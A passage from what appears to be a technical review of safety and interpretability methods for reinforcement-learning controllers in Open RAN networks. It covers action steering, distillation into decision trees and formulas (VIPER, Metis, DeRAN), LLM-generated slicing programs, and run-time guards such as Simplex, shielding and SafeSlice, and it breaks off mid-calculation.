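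SIA's version, called action refinement, takes a KPI's current state and its predicted next state and looks up which action had the highest average reward when the KPI made that transition before. If that average exceeds the average for the agent's own choice by more than a set margin, 3% in the experiments, SIA overrides the agent. The check takes a third of a millisecond. Action refinement increased the slicing agent's cumulative reward by 25.7%, while EXPLORA's steering increased it by 1.8%. SIA used forecasts and EXPLORA did not, so the comparison reflects the value of the forecasts as well as of the method. Even so, a gain of this size without retraining is a strong argument for keeping the trained policy and correcting it.

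This does not guarantee safety, because all these rules except the reversed one favour actions that give a higher reward or a better KPI on average. Suppose that cutting the low-latency slice from 12 PRBs to 3 has usually raised the broadband bitrate enough to increase the total reward by 5%. SIA would then make the cut even where the agent had decided against it. The rule also favours familiar actions. If the agent's choice has no record in the current state, SIA sets its expected reward to zero, and almost any action with a good history will replace it. In an emergency, the right action may well be one that the agent has rarely taken.

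Fiandrino and colleagues distinguish steering from shielding, which forbids actions considered dangerous. Duttagupta and colleagues come closer to a prohibition in one experiment, where they barred the scheduler from serving a certain user for about 500 time steps. Deleting the user from each decision made the cumulative reward fall quickly. SymbXRL searched its records for similar situations in which the agent had left that user out, and chose the past action that had earned the highest reward. With this method, the reward rose and the user stayed off the schedule throughout. However, the search can succeed only if the agent has previously done what the operator now requires.

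## The case for replacing the neural network with rules people can read

Steering can occasionally overrule a neural network, but the network still makes most of the decisions, and engineers still rely on a second program to explain those decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to this arrangement wherever a decision has serious consequences. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. Engineers also have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

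Rudin's remedy is to use a model that people can read. Suppose a decision tree agrees with the slicing xApp on 90% of its actions. As an explanation of the xApp, the tree is wrong about one action in ten. But if the operator switches the neural network off and uses the tree to control the cell, the tree describes every decision correctly, since it makes them. The tree may perform worse than the network where the two disagree, and engineers can measure by how much.

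Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, although many engineers expect interpretable models to perform much worse. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results brought larger gains, because it exposed mistakes in the data. Her argument should also apply to radio networks, since KPIs are structured and meaningful. However, her examples are predictions, such as the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, rather than control, where a mistake changes the next state and can lead the controller into situations that its rules were never fitted to.

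Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* that operators of computer networks want simple, fixed rules that map inputs to outputs, and have little use for an account of which neurons were active. Neural controllers are also hard to adjust for a temporary need. For example, an operator who has to move traffic off a link cannot tell from the weights where to send it.

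### Copying a neural policy into a tree

The usual way to obtain a readable policy is distillation, in which engineers train a neural network (the teacher) and then fit a simpler model (the student), such as a decision tree, to reproduce its actions. Training a tree directly by trial and error is much harder. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) compares the two approaches on the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a cart. A tree trained with an older trial-and-error method scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs, while a distilled tree with three nodes scored 200.

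The simplest kind of distillation, behaviour cloning, records the states the teacher visits and fits the student to the teacher's actions there. This fails when a mistake by the student leads to a state the teacher never visited. If the teacher never lets the low-latency buffer grow beyond 20 packets, the records don't show what to do at 60. A method called DAgger fixes this by letting the student run the system. It labels each state the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken, adds these examples to the training data, fits the student again, and repeats.

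Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, also takes into account that some decisions matter more than others. It picks training examples in proportion to

$$w(s) = V^{*}(s) - \min_a Q^{*}(s,a),$$

where $V^{*}(s)$ is the return the teacher expects from state $s$, and $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the return if it takes action $a$ once and then carries on as usual. Suppose that in a quiet cell the expected return is 70 and the worst division of PRBs would reduce it to 68. The weight is 2. If the worst division during a rush would reduce it to 20, the weight is 50, so VIPER samples the rush 25 times as often as its frequency alone would justify. The tree can then spend its limited number of branches where a wrong action is costly.

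On the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree earned 96% of the teacher's reward but had 9,757 nodes, far too many for anyone to read.

Copying a neural network into a decision tree can introduce faults. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wobbles and may miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault, though it may have had others that the researchers could not search for. The researchers traced the fault to part of the tree and fixed it by adding one node at the top. The solver then proved that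 the repaired tree never loses.

Meng and colleagues brought distillation to networking in their tool Metis. It follows the same steps as VIPER, then prunes the branches that contribute least. For a video-streaming controller, Metis cut a tree of up to 1,000 leaves to 200 and lost less than 0.6% of the teacher's viewing quality. For a controller that schedules data-centre traffic, the loss was under 2%, and the tree produced decisions about 27 times as fast as the neural network. Two hundred leaves is still a lot to read, about as many as in the Trustee tree that Patel and colleagues found hard to follow.

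Distillation can also copy the neural network's faults. On a steady 3,000 kbit/s link, the video controller should always have chosen the 2,850 kbit/s version, but it did so only 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between a lower and a higher bitrate. The tree distilled from it did the same. Meng and colleagues added more examples of the neglected bitrates to the tree's training data and refitted it, without retraining the network. On average, the new tree gave about 1% better viewing quality than the network.

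### From KPIs to concepts, formulas and rules

A tree built on raw KPIs tends to be large because it needs many branches to express an idea such as "the neighbouring cell is overloaded". DeRAN, the system in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the student these ideas as inputs. Experts list a few concepts for each task and specify which KPIs may contribute to each one. For slicing there are four:

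| Concept | KPIs it may use |
|---|---|
| $c_0$, broadband demand | Throughput, volume of data sent |
| $c_1$, low-latency stress | Channel quality, delay |
| $c_2$, slice load | PRB use of the three slices |
| $c_3$, channel quality | Channel quality |

Small neural networks turn the KPIs into concept values between 0 and 1, and they are trained without labels for those values. During training, a temporary linear layer reconstructs the teacher's outputs from the concepts, and the small networks learn whatever values make the reconstruction most accurate. The experts therefore choose a concept's name and inputs, but the teacher's behaviour determines what a stress value of 0.9 means.

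DeRAN then looks for a formula for each slice. Another neural network proposes formulas symbol by symbol, using the concepts, constants, basic arithmetic, logarithms and exponentials. Each formula is scored on how well its output $\hat z_t$ matches the teacher's output $z_t$ over $N$ recorded steps:

$$J = \left(1 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(\hat z_t - z_t)^2\right)^{-1}.$$

A perfect copy scores 1, and a mean squared error of 0.25 gives 0.8. The search rejects formulas that are too deeply nested, and it uses only recorded data, so a bad candidate never reaches the base station. One set of results was

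$$\begin{aligned}
z_{\text{broadband}} &= 1.32\,c_3 - 1.86\,c_2 + \log(1+c_0) - 0.45\,c_1 + 0.62\,c_0c_3,\\
z_{\text{low-latency}} &= 1.26\,c_1^2 + 1.74\,c_1 - 0.74\,c_3 + 0.62\,c_1c_2,\\
z_{\text{machine}} &= 0.23\,c_3 + \frac{1}{c_0 + c_1 + 1.42} - 0.36\log(1+c_2).
\end{aligned}$$

These outputs are scores that must be converted into shares of the spectrum. The paper does not state the conversion, but it calls the scores logits, which suggests the softmax function. Softmax gives slice $i$ the share $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The table below assumes softmax and natural logarithms, with broadband demand at 0.8, slice load at 0.5 and channel quality at 0.6.

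| Slice | Score, stress 0.2 | Share | Score, stress 0.9 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband | 0.66 | 43% | 0.34 | 10% |
| Low-latency | 0.02 | 23% | 2.42 | 80% |
| Machine-type | 0.41 | 34% | 0.31 | 10% |

When low-latency stress rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the low-latency slice gets most of the cell's resources. An engineer can see why, because the slice's score contains both $c_1$ and $c_1^2$. The engineer can also calculate the slice's minimum share by hand from the formulas, which nobody could do with a neural network. The minimum is 2.9%, and it occurs when stress and slice load are 0 and the other two concepts are 1. An operator can therefore judge whether that share is too low before switching the controller on.

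However, the conversion from scores to shares matters as much as the formulas. If DeRAN divided each score by the total, the low-latency share in the calm case would be 1.5% instead of 23%. With no stress, the low-latency score would be negative, and the division would not produce a valid share. A reader needs every step from KPI to PRB, but the published formulas cover only the middle steps.

For yes-or-no decisions, DeRAN learns IF-THEN rules. Its second task is handover, which means moving a phone from its current cell to a neighbouring one. During training, each condition has a confidence between 0 and 1, and a rule's strength is the product of its conditions' confidences. If the neighbour's signal is strong with confidence 0.9 and its load is low with confidence 0.2, the rule "if both, switch" has strength 0.18. Each rule also has a learned weight, and the weighted strengths add up to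 a score for each action. This makes the scores smooth enough for ordinary neural-network training. Afterwards DeRAN drops the rules with little weight and turns the rest into a plain list:

```
if neighbour signal - current signal > 0.12
   and neighbour load < 0.47:                    switch
else if current signal < 0.32
   and neighbour signal > 0.58:                  switch
else if service degradation > 0.50
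   and neighbour signal > 0.63
   and neighbour load < 0.42:                    switch
else:                                            stay
```

Reading the list shows that no rule uses the load of the current cell, although it is one of the five handover concepts. It also shows that the rule for a weak current signal does not depend on the neighbour's load, so a phone that is losing its connection will move even to a crowded cell.

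The rule about service degradation can send a phone back and forth between two cells. Suppose the current cell's signal is 0.8, the neighbour's is 0.7, both loads are 0.3, and degradation is 0.6. The rule switches the phone to the neighbour. If the poor service has a cause other than the cell, such as a fault deeper in the network, degradation stays at 0.6 and the same rule sends the phone back at the next decision. DeRAN reports occasional back-and-forth handovers and attributes them to extreme load.

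### Guards around the formulas

DeRAN copies the teacher one slice at a time, so the combined action may break a limit that applies to all the slices together. Two run-time guards check the combined action, and one of them applies fixed corrections, such as rescaling shares that add up to more than the total or raising a value to its minimum.

The other guard handles promises about throughput and delay, which depend on what happens after the action. It stores past actions that were followed by acceptable service, along with the concept values at the time. A small neural network estimates the risk of each proposed action. If the risk is too high, the guard substitutes the stored action whose concept values are closest to the current ones. An action's success in a similar situation is good evidence that it will work again, but not a guarantee. An engineer investigating such a substitution also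 needs the guard's records, because the formula did not produce the action that reached the base station.

### Results on a live testbed

The researchers tested DeRAN on an indoor 5G network with several cells and 14 smartphones. Each controller made a decision every 500 milliseconds and was tested in five runs of 10,000 decisions, about 83 minutes each. DeRAN earned 78% of the teacher's cumulative reward in slicing and 87% in handover. The researchers also ran policies made with Metis and SymbXRL. They measured a policy's size by counting its smallest parts, such as variables and operators in a formula or nodes in a tree.

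| Policy | Median reward (slicing / handover) | Size (slicing / handover) | 99th-percentile decision time, ms (slicing / handover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0.75 / 0.76 | not given | 3.8 / 3.1 |
| DeRAN | 0.65 / 0.70 | 56 / 26 | 0.27 / 0.19 |
| SymbXRL | 0.55 / 0.55 | 206 / 152 | 0.95 / 0.82 |
| Metis | 0.38 / 0.45 | 532 / 103 | 0.11 / 0.07 |

DeRAN's advantage over the other readable policies is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers fitted the Metis trees only to the teacher's own records and left out the step in which the teacher corrects the student's mistakes. Meng and colleagues had included that step because imperfect trees drift away from the teacher. SymbXRL was built to describe and steer a neural policy, not to run a network without one. The size count includes DeRAN's formulas and rules but omits the neural networks that compute the concepts.

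The differences in decision time matter little here, because even the teacher's slowest slicing decision took 7.2 milliseconds and decisions are 500 milliseconds apart. The reduction in memory, from 410 to 18 megabytes, may matter more on a RIC that hosts many xApps.

### Where the safety came from

In slicing, DeRAN missed users' throughput targets about half as often as the teacher (3.6% against 7.4%). With 12 phones, 3.6% is still about 3,100 misses an hour. An ablation study, in which the researchers removed or replaced one part of the system at a time, suggests that the improvement did not come from the readable formulas.

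| Version | Reward, % of teacher's | Throughput misses | Delay misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher, no guards | 100 | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| Full DeRAN | 78.2 | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Without fixed corrections | 76.3 | 12.0% | 5.9% |
| Without stored safe decisions | 75.2 | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| Without either guard | 62.2 | 17.6% | 15.8% |
| Neural student on the same concepts, with guards | 86.8 | 2.9% | 1.8% |

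Without the guards, the formulas missed throughput targets more than twice as often as the teacher and delay targets about ten times as often. Adding the guards made the service better than the teacher's. A neural student with the same guards missed fewer throughput targets and earned a higher reward than full DeRAN, but it missed more delay targets.

The study doesn't test the teacher with the guards, which is the comparison an operator would most want to see. The design seems to allow this. The guards need a proposed division and the current concept values, and the small networks could compute those values alongside the teacher. If the guarded teacher kept most of its reward and missed as few targets as DeRAN, the safety argument for replacing it would largely disappear. Readability would still be a reason to replace it, since engineers could inspect and repair the formulas.

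That argument is weaker for DeRAN than for a plain decision tree, because neural networks still compute the concepts. If they output low stress while the low-latency slice is in trouble, the formula will give the slice too few resources, even if the formula itself is sound. The researchers checked the concepts with Integrated Gradients, a feature-attribution method that gives the kind of post-hoc explanation the formulas were meant to replace. The check showed that each concept responds only to its assigned KPIs, which the design already guarantees. It also showed that the effects have sensible directions, with stress rising as the channel gets worse, and this is more informative. However, the paper lists the other input to stress as delay in one place and as an error rate in another, the kind of inconsistency an audit is supposed to catch.

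In handover, a concept such as the neighbour's load depends on two KPIs of one cell, so an engineer could plot it as a surface and inspect all of it. The slicing concepts combine measurements from up to 14 phones, and no simple plot would show how a concept depends on all of them.

DeRAN's design also lets the teacher keep learning and refits the student to its new behaviour. The student stayed fixed in the experiments, but an operator who used the refitting would have to audit the new formulas.

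### The price of readability

In the ablation study for the slicing task, a neural student using the same concepts as the formulas earned 86.8% of the teacher's reward, while the formulas earned 78.2%. Requiring short formulas therefore lowered the reward by roughly 8.6 percentage points. The other 13.2 points were lost through compressing the KPIs into four concepts, imperfect copying, and the guards' interventions. In handover, the rules and the neural student both earned about 87%, so requiring readable rules did not lower the reward beyond the loss from using concepts. Good formulas did need the concepts, however, since slicing formulas built directly on the KPIs earned only 58.3%.

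Results from other control tasks are similar. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distilled neural teachers into about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny neural networks. The small policies almost always matched their teachers on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but did worse on average on simulated robots. Some readable policies solved Pong, where the state has 20 numbers, but none solved Seaquest, where it has 180. The slicing state in DeRAN's test had up to 168 numbers (12 KPIs for each of up to 14 phones), which may be why the concepts helped so much.

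Kohler and colleagues also found that behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger, which supports the suspicion that the DeRAN comparison understated Metis's performance. No type of policy gave the best balance of readability and reward on every task. They measured readability by a policy's running time and size in bytes, without human readers. Sometimes a tree was more readable by one measure and a small neural network by the other.

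Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled ten teachers into trees with at most 1,024 leaves.

| Task | Teacher's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (CartPole) | 500 | 488 |
| Swimming robot (Swimmer) | 355 | 355 |
| Landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) | 149 | 233 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

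In the landing task, the tree did better than its teacher, possibly because the teacher had fitted its training conditions too closely. In the running and walking tasks, the trees lost about half the reward, and Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on leaves caused this. Bastani and colleagues' much larger tree for a running robot had kept 96% of its teacher's reward, but that teacher was different and weaker. For such tasks, a tree that performs well may be too large for engineers to read.

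Ringer and Tokic's best pruning method counts how often the policy visits each node and removes the least-visited ones, as long as the average reward stays above a limit. This is risky for a safety-critical controller because the method could delete the rule the operator cares about most. A branch for a rare emergency is seldom used and may hardly affect the average. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, but their test protects only those that affect the measured reward. An operator could add emergencies to the test runs or exempt certain branches from pruning.

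Part of the performance loss may come from distillation itself, since a student can lose information that its teacher had. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents SYMPOL, which avoids that loss by training a tree directly with reinforcement learning. *BASIL* (2025) evolves symbolic rules without a teacher, and these rules matched deep reinforcement learning on most of the control benchmarks tested. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, 2026) reports evolved policies that reached nearly 100% correct performance but needed much more computation and longer training than a neural network.

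### The defenders' reply

Defenders of readable policies can accept that these policies often earn less reward and still prefer them, because reward is only the training score. In DeRAN's slicing test, the version with 78% of the teacher's reward kept more of the operator's promises. Rudin would add that the main benefit is that engineers who understand a model can keep improving it, which a comparison at one moment misses. The Metis tree that surpassed its teacher after a change to its training data is a small example.

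Recent work strengthens this reply by showing that large language models can write control programs directly. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) reports policies of under 35 lines for several control tasks. In that method, the language model proposes the program's structure and a numerical search sets its constants. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, used a similar search to write web caching rules that outperformed established ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a different approach for Open RAN in *inRAN*, a system that learns a readable model of how the network responds and uses a solver to choose safe actions based on that model.

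Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) report the most relevant test so far in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*. A language model writes slicing controllers as short Python programs, a simulator scores them, and the model revises the best ones. This happens offline, so no language model runs in the control loop. The researchers then ran the winning program unchanged on a 5G testbed with two devices. One device's slice had a guaranteed 80 Mbit/s, and the other received whatever was left.

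When the researchers weakened the guaranteed slice's signal, even 90% of the PRBs gave it only 37 Mbit/s. The program detected that the target was unreachable and released the PRBs. The other slice then reached 229 Mbit/s, compared with 158 Mbit/s under the best fixed division. This result does not show how the program would compare with a trained neural controller, and it is based on one two-minute run per condition.

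The study's best evidence for readability comes from a separate simulation, in which a calibration error made one program miss its service targets 79.9% of the time. The researchers found the error by reading the code and changed one line, which reduced the miss rate to 2.2%. A readable controller can still perform very badly, but fixing this one did not require new data or retraining.

Readable code also lets an operator object to a controller's objective. The program stopped protecting the guaranteed slice because every miss scored the same, whether the slice received 79 Mbit/s or almost nothing. That may be reasonable for a video service with a contractual minimum. But if the slice carried commands to a crane, 37 Mbit/s might be plenty to keep the crane under control, and an engineer who read the release rule could remove it before the program ran.

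## The case for checking every action at run time

An operator could protect against such a release rule without finding it in the code. A few lines of software between the controller and the base station could block any command that would leave the crane's slice short of spectrum, whichever program or neural network issued it. Such a run-time guard checks each proposed action and can replace it before it takes effect.

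Relying on a guard means that very little software has to be correct. A neural policy has too many weights for anyone to check, and retraining changes them. The rule "never give the low-latency slice fewer than eight PRBs" is a single comparison, which an engineer can test for every possible command. The rule holds for any policy, so nobody has to understand the policy, and the operator can retrain the xApp or buy another vendor's without repeating the safety work. DeRAN's results also support this argument, since its readable formulas met fewer service commitments than the neural network until the researchers added guards.

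Some limits are harder to enforce than others. Lu and colleagues list SLA requirements, bounds on transmit power, limits on interference, and restrictions on actions that could destabilize a live service. A guard can compare a commanded transmit power directly with its bound, but to enforce a limit on delay, it has to predict the command's effect, and the prediction may be wrong.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

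Control engineers know this arrangement as the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. An advanced controller, which may be too complex to verify, normally runs the system. A simple fallback controller performs less well, but engineers have tested it thoroughly or proved that it works. A monitor watches the system's state and switches to the fallback when necessary.

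The monitor must intervene while the fallback can still recover. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. The monitor allows the advanced controller's action only if every state that could follow is also in $R$. A system that starts in $R$ therefore never breaks its limits, because either the advanced action leads to another state in $R$ or the fallback takes over from a state where it still works. This holds however the advanced controller chooses its actions.

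The Boeing 777 pairs a sophisticated flight control law with a simpler one derived from the 747. The F-16 fighter has a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and takes control at the last moment when an automatic roll and pull-up would still clear the ground. In this case, the advanced controller that cannot be verified is the human pilot. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

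Aviation engineers call the general method run-time assurance, and ASTM International published a standard for it in 2017, originally for drones. The method also suits learned controllers. In 2023, neural networks flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed fighter. The X-62A's software disconnects an experimental controller that exceeds preset limits, and safety pilots were also on board for the dogfights.

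Aircraft guards benefit from accurate equations of motion and from a recovery manoeuvre that works in most positions. A radio network may have neither.

### A shield built from a specification

Engineers can also compute a guard automatically. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute one, called a shield, from a formal specification and a rough model of the system. Its example from industrial control is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, so a learning agent controls the valve to save energy.

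The specification uses linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $G$ means "always", and $X$ means "at the next step", here one second later:

$$G(\text{level}>0)\;\wedge\;G(\text{level}<100)\;\wedge\;G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big).$$

A fourth condition repeats the third with "open" and "close" exchanged.

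The valve rules can be drawn as a diagram with six states. From "open, free to change", the command to close leads to "closed, two seconds to go", then "closed, one second to go", and then "closed, free to change". Reopening the valve passes through two other waiting states. Reversing the valve during any waiting state leads to a seventh state, "error". A second diagram describes how the water level can change in one second with the valve open or closed, and leaves out everything else, including the heater.

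Combining the two diagrams gives a game with 602 states. In each round, the environment picks any water level that the model allows, and the system answers with a valve command. The algorithm starts with all the states that are not errors. It removes every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the system no command leading to a remaining state, and repeats this until there is nothing more to remove. If $W$ is the set of states that remain, the shield permits the commands

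$$\{a : \delta(g,l,a)\in W\},$$

where $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the state that follows state $g$, observation $l$ and command $a$.

Simple arithmetic gives the same limits. Once opened, the valve stays open for at least three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nothing flows out, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Once closed, it stays closed for at least three seconds, which can lower the level by 3 litres, so when the water has run low, the valve must stay open until the level reaches 4 litres. Between these limits the agent is free to save energy. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks a command only if some behaviour allowed by the model could then lead to a violation.

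A shield can list the permitted actions before the agent chooses, or replace a forbidden action afterwards. As *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines replacement, if the policy's output $O$ for input $I$ violates the specification, the shield outputs an $O'$ that satisfies it. Replacement works with a trained policy without retraining it. But an agent that trains behind a shield that replaces actions may never learn to avoid forbidden ones, because the shield always corrects them. The operator then has to keep the shield for as long as the policy runs.

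The guarantee also depends on the model. If a faulty valve lets in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The system wins the game whenever behaviour falls outside the model, so the proof doesn't cover what happens next.

### Ericsson's antenna tilts

Ericsson's researchers tested several guards for antenna tilt control in 2020 and 2021. Tilting a base station's antenna down gives a stronger signal over a smaller area and causes less interference in neighbouring cells, but too much tilt leaves people at the cell's edge without coverage. Operators usually adjust tilt with rules written by experts. The researchers simulated a city with seven base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users, in which a learning agent could raise a cell's tilt, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

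Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues (2020), in *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on records of decisions made by operators' existing policy. Wherever the records held too few examples of an action in a similar situation, the learned policy had to follow the existing one. The learned policy closed about 87% of the gap in average reward between the existing policy and the best policy the researchers found.

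The results depended heavily on how many examples the method required. The paper's formula for counting similar examples adds up their distances from the current situation, so the least familiar situations get the highest counts. This may be a misprint, but a program with the same error would use the learned policy in the situations with the least data.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Antenna Tilt Optimisation using Shielding and Multiple Baselines* (Feghhi, Aumayr and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield that chooses between actions proposed by the agent and by one or more established policies. A neural network predicts the coverage, capacity and quality that would follow each action, and the shield carries out the action with the best predicted result. Early in training, an agent without the shield performed much worse than the expert rules. The agent with the shield stayed close to the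 rules and slightly outperformed them.

Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Safe RAN control*, built a shield from temporal logic. *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (Nikou and Orlić, 2021) demonstrates an interface where an engineer selects a specification and sees chosen actions in blue and blocked ones in red. No one had a ready-made model of how KPIs respond to antenna tilt, so the researchers estimated one from the agent's training records. They kept only the KPIs named in the specification, sorted their values into a few ranges, and calculated how likely each action was to lead from one state to another. The shield blocked an action if it had a 10% probability of leading to a violation.

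With one specification, the share of safe states rose from 76% to 81.6%, and the cumulative reward also rose, by 68.5%. In another comparison, there were 639 unsafe states with the shield and 994 without it. These improvements fall far short of the guarantee for the water tank, partly because of the 10% threshold. If ten successive actions each carry an independent 9% risk, the shield permits them all, and the chance of at least one violation is 61%.

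Ericsson had also tried reinforcement learning in two live networks and announced good results (Ericsson, 2021). Ericsson's *AI*, an article from the same report, gives the details. In Málaga, an agent adjusted the antennas of 127 cells belonging to the operator MásMóvil. It made eight rounds of changes in five weeks, without experts filtering them, and download speeds in busy hours rose by 12%. In Switzerland, Swisscom reduced transmit power by 20% on average while throughput rose by 5.5%.

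The article describes no formal shield. Ericsson first trained the agents on simulators or emulators, and in Málaga the agent made small changes in eight rounds over five weeks. Engineers therefore had about four days after each round to measure the effect and intervene, whereas a slicing xApp would give them less than a second. Ericsson now offers a tilt rApp based on reinforcement learning. Its listing gives "No" under "Closed loop", which suggests that people approve the changes, although it also describes the process as automated, including carrying out the changes.

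### Penalties in training and corrections in use

Researchers who work on slicing have mostly tried to keep controllers within limits through training. The self-adjusting penalty they usually rely on is called the Lagrangian method. It combines the return $J(\pi)$ and the cost $J_C(\pi)$ in one score:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of exceeding the limit $d$. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

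$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose that the limit is 10, $\eta$ is 0.1, and $\lambda$ starts at 0. If the policy's cost is 14, the price rises to 0.4. If the improved policy costs 12, the price rises to 0.6, and if the next one costs 9, it falls to 0.5.

$\lambda$ has no role after training. The policy's weights reflect the one limit and the one range of traffic used in training. If the operator tightens the limit from 10 milliseconds to 5, the policy will behave as before until it learns from new experience.

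A safety layer instead corrects individual actions. If it predicts that the proposed action $a_t$ will break a limit, it looks for the nearest action $a'_t$ that should not:

$$\min_{a'_t}\ \tfrac12\lVert a'_t-a_t\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat C_i(s_t,a'_t)\le\omega_i\ \text{ for every slice } i.$$

Here $\hat C_i$ is the predicted cost for slice $i$, such as its latency, and $\omega_i$ is the limit. Since the limit is an input to this calculation, a new limit takes effect at the next decision.

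For example, a controller might propose 50% of the spectrum for video, 20% for voice and 30% for virtual reality (VR), when VR needs 40%. The layer could choose 40, 20 and 40, at a distance of $\sqrt{10^2+10^2}=14.1$ from the proposal, or 45, 15 and 40, at a distance of $\sqrt{5^2+5^2+10^2}=12.2$. It picks the second because that is closer to the proposal, even if losing five percentage points hurts voice far more than losing ten hurts video.

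### SafeSlice

A slicing agent trained offline still needs such corrections, because it may take thousands more steps to adapt to a live network. At ten decisions a second, 20,000 steps take 33 minutes. In *Safe and Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning-based O-RAN Slicing*, Nagib, Abou-zeid and Hassanein (2023) tried to make this period less risky by letting experienced policies guide a new agent. Reward variance fell by at least 64.6%, but their method didn't check individual actions. Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025) added a safety layer in *SafeSlice*.

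The SafeSlice agent learns from the reward

$$R=W_u\left(1-\frac{\sum_s b_s}{B}\right)+W_l\sum_s W_s\,\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_{1,s}(l_s-c_{2,s})}}.$$

The first term rewards the agent for leaving spectrum unused, where $b_s$ is the bandwidth that slice $s$ consumes and $B$ is the total bandwidth. The second rewards low latency $l_s$ in each slice. The weights $W_u$ and $W_l$ are both 0.5, and $W_s$ is the priority of slice $s$. The constant $c_{2,s}$ is the latency limit, and $c_{1,s}$ determines how sharply the reward falls around that limit.

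With a limit of 10 milliseconds and an illustrative $c_1$ of 1, the fraction is 0.99 at a latency of 5 milliseconds, 0.73 at 9, 0.50 at 10 and 0.12 at 12. The agent therefore loses reward before latency reaches the limit, which makes the reward risk-sensitive. The curve is almost flat far above the limit, so the agent gains almost nothing by reducing latency from 40 milliseconds to 20.

The safety layer uses a separate model, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict the average latency of a slice's users over the next 100 milliseconds. The model's inputs are the proposed allocation, each slice's share of recent traffic, and the latest measured latency. If the predicted latency exceeds the limit, the model evaluates the other possible allocations, and the layer picks the nearest one whose predicted latency is within the limit. Because the traffic shares stay the same if traffic doubles in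 every slice, only the measured latency can indicate that the cell is busier.

Nagib and colleagues tested SafeSlice in a simulated cell with video, voice and VR slices. The VR traffic came from recordings of two real games, and mathematical models generated the rest. All agents trained with a VR latency limit of 10 milliseconds. The researchers then tested them on familiar or unfamiliar traffic, with either the same limit or a stricter one of 5 milliseconds.

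One baseline used the same reward and learning algorithm (advantage actor-critic) as SafeSlice but had no safety layer. It failed to keep average latency within the limit in all four kinds of test, so the reward alone was not enough. Another baseline, a Lagrangian agent, performed well only in conditions like those of its training. SafeSlice stayed within the long-term limit and, compared with the baselines, reduced violations in individual 100-millisecond windows by up to 93.24%, average latency by up to 83.23%, and spectrum use by up to 22.13%. The baseline without the safety layer used the least spectrum, so the spectrum saving must be relative to the Lagrangian agent.

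These are large improvements, but they don't show how many violations remain. If a baseline broke the limit in 1,000 of the 10,000 windows in a test, a reduction of 93.24% would leave 68 violations, or about one every 15 seconds. Within each window, the limit applies only to the average latency across VR users. The experiment also defined cost as VR users' latency alone, so the safety layer did not check whether its corrections harmed voice or video.

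### How wrong the prediction can be

The latency model had a root-mean-square error of 4.42 on test data, where latencies ranged from 0 to 50 milliseconds. This is fairly accurate for such a wide range, but it is a large error when the limit is 10 or 5. Suppose the errors are unbiased and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.42 milliseconds, and the model predicts 4.8 milliseconds for an action. The safety layer would let it through under either limit. The chances of breaking the limits are

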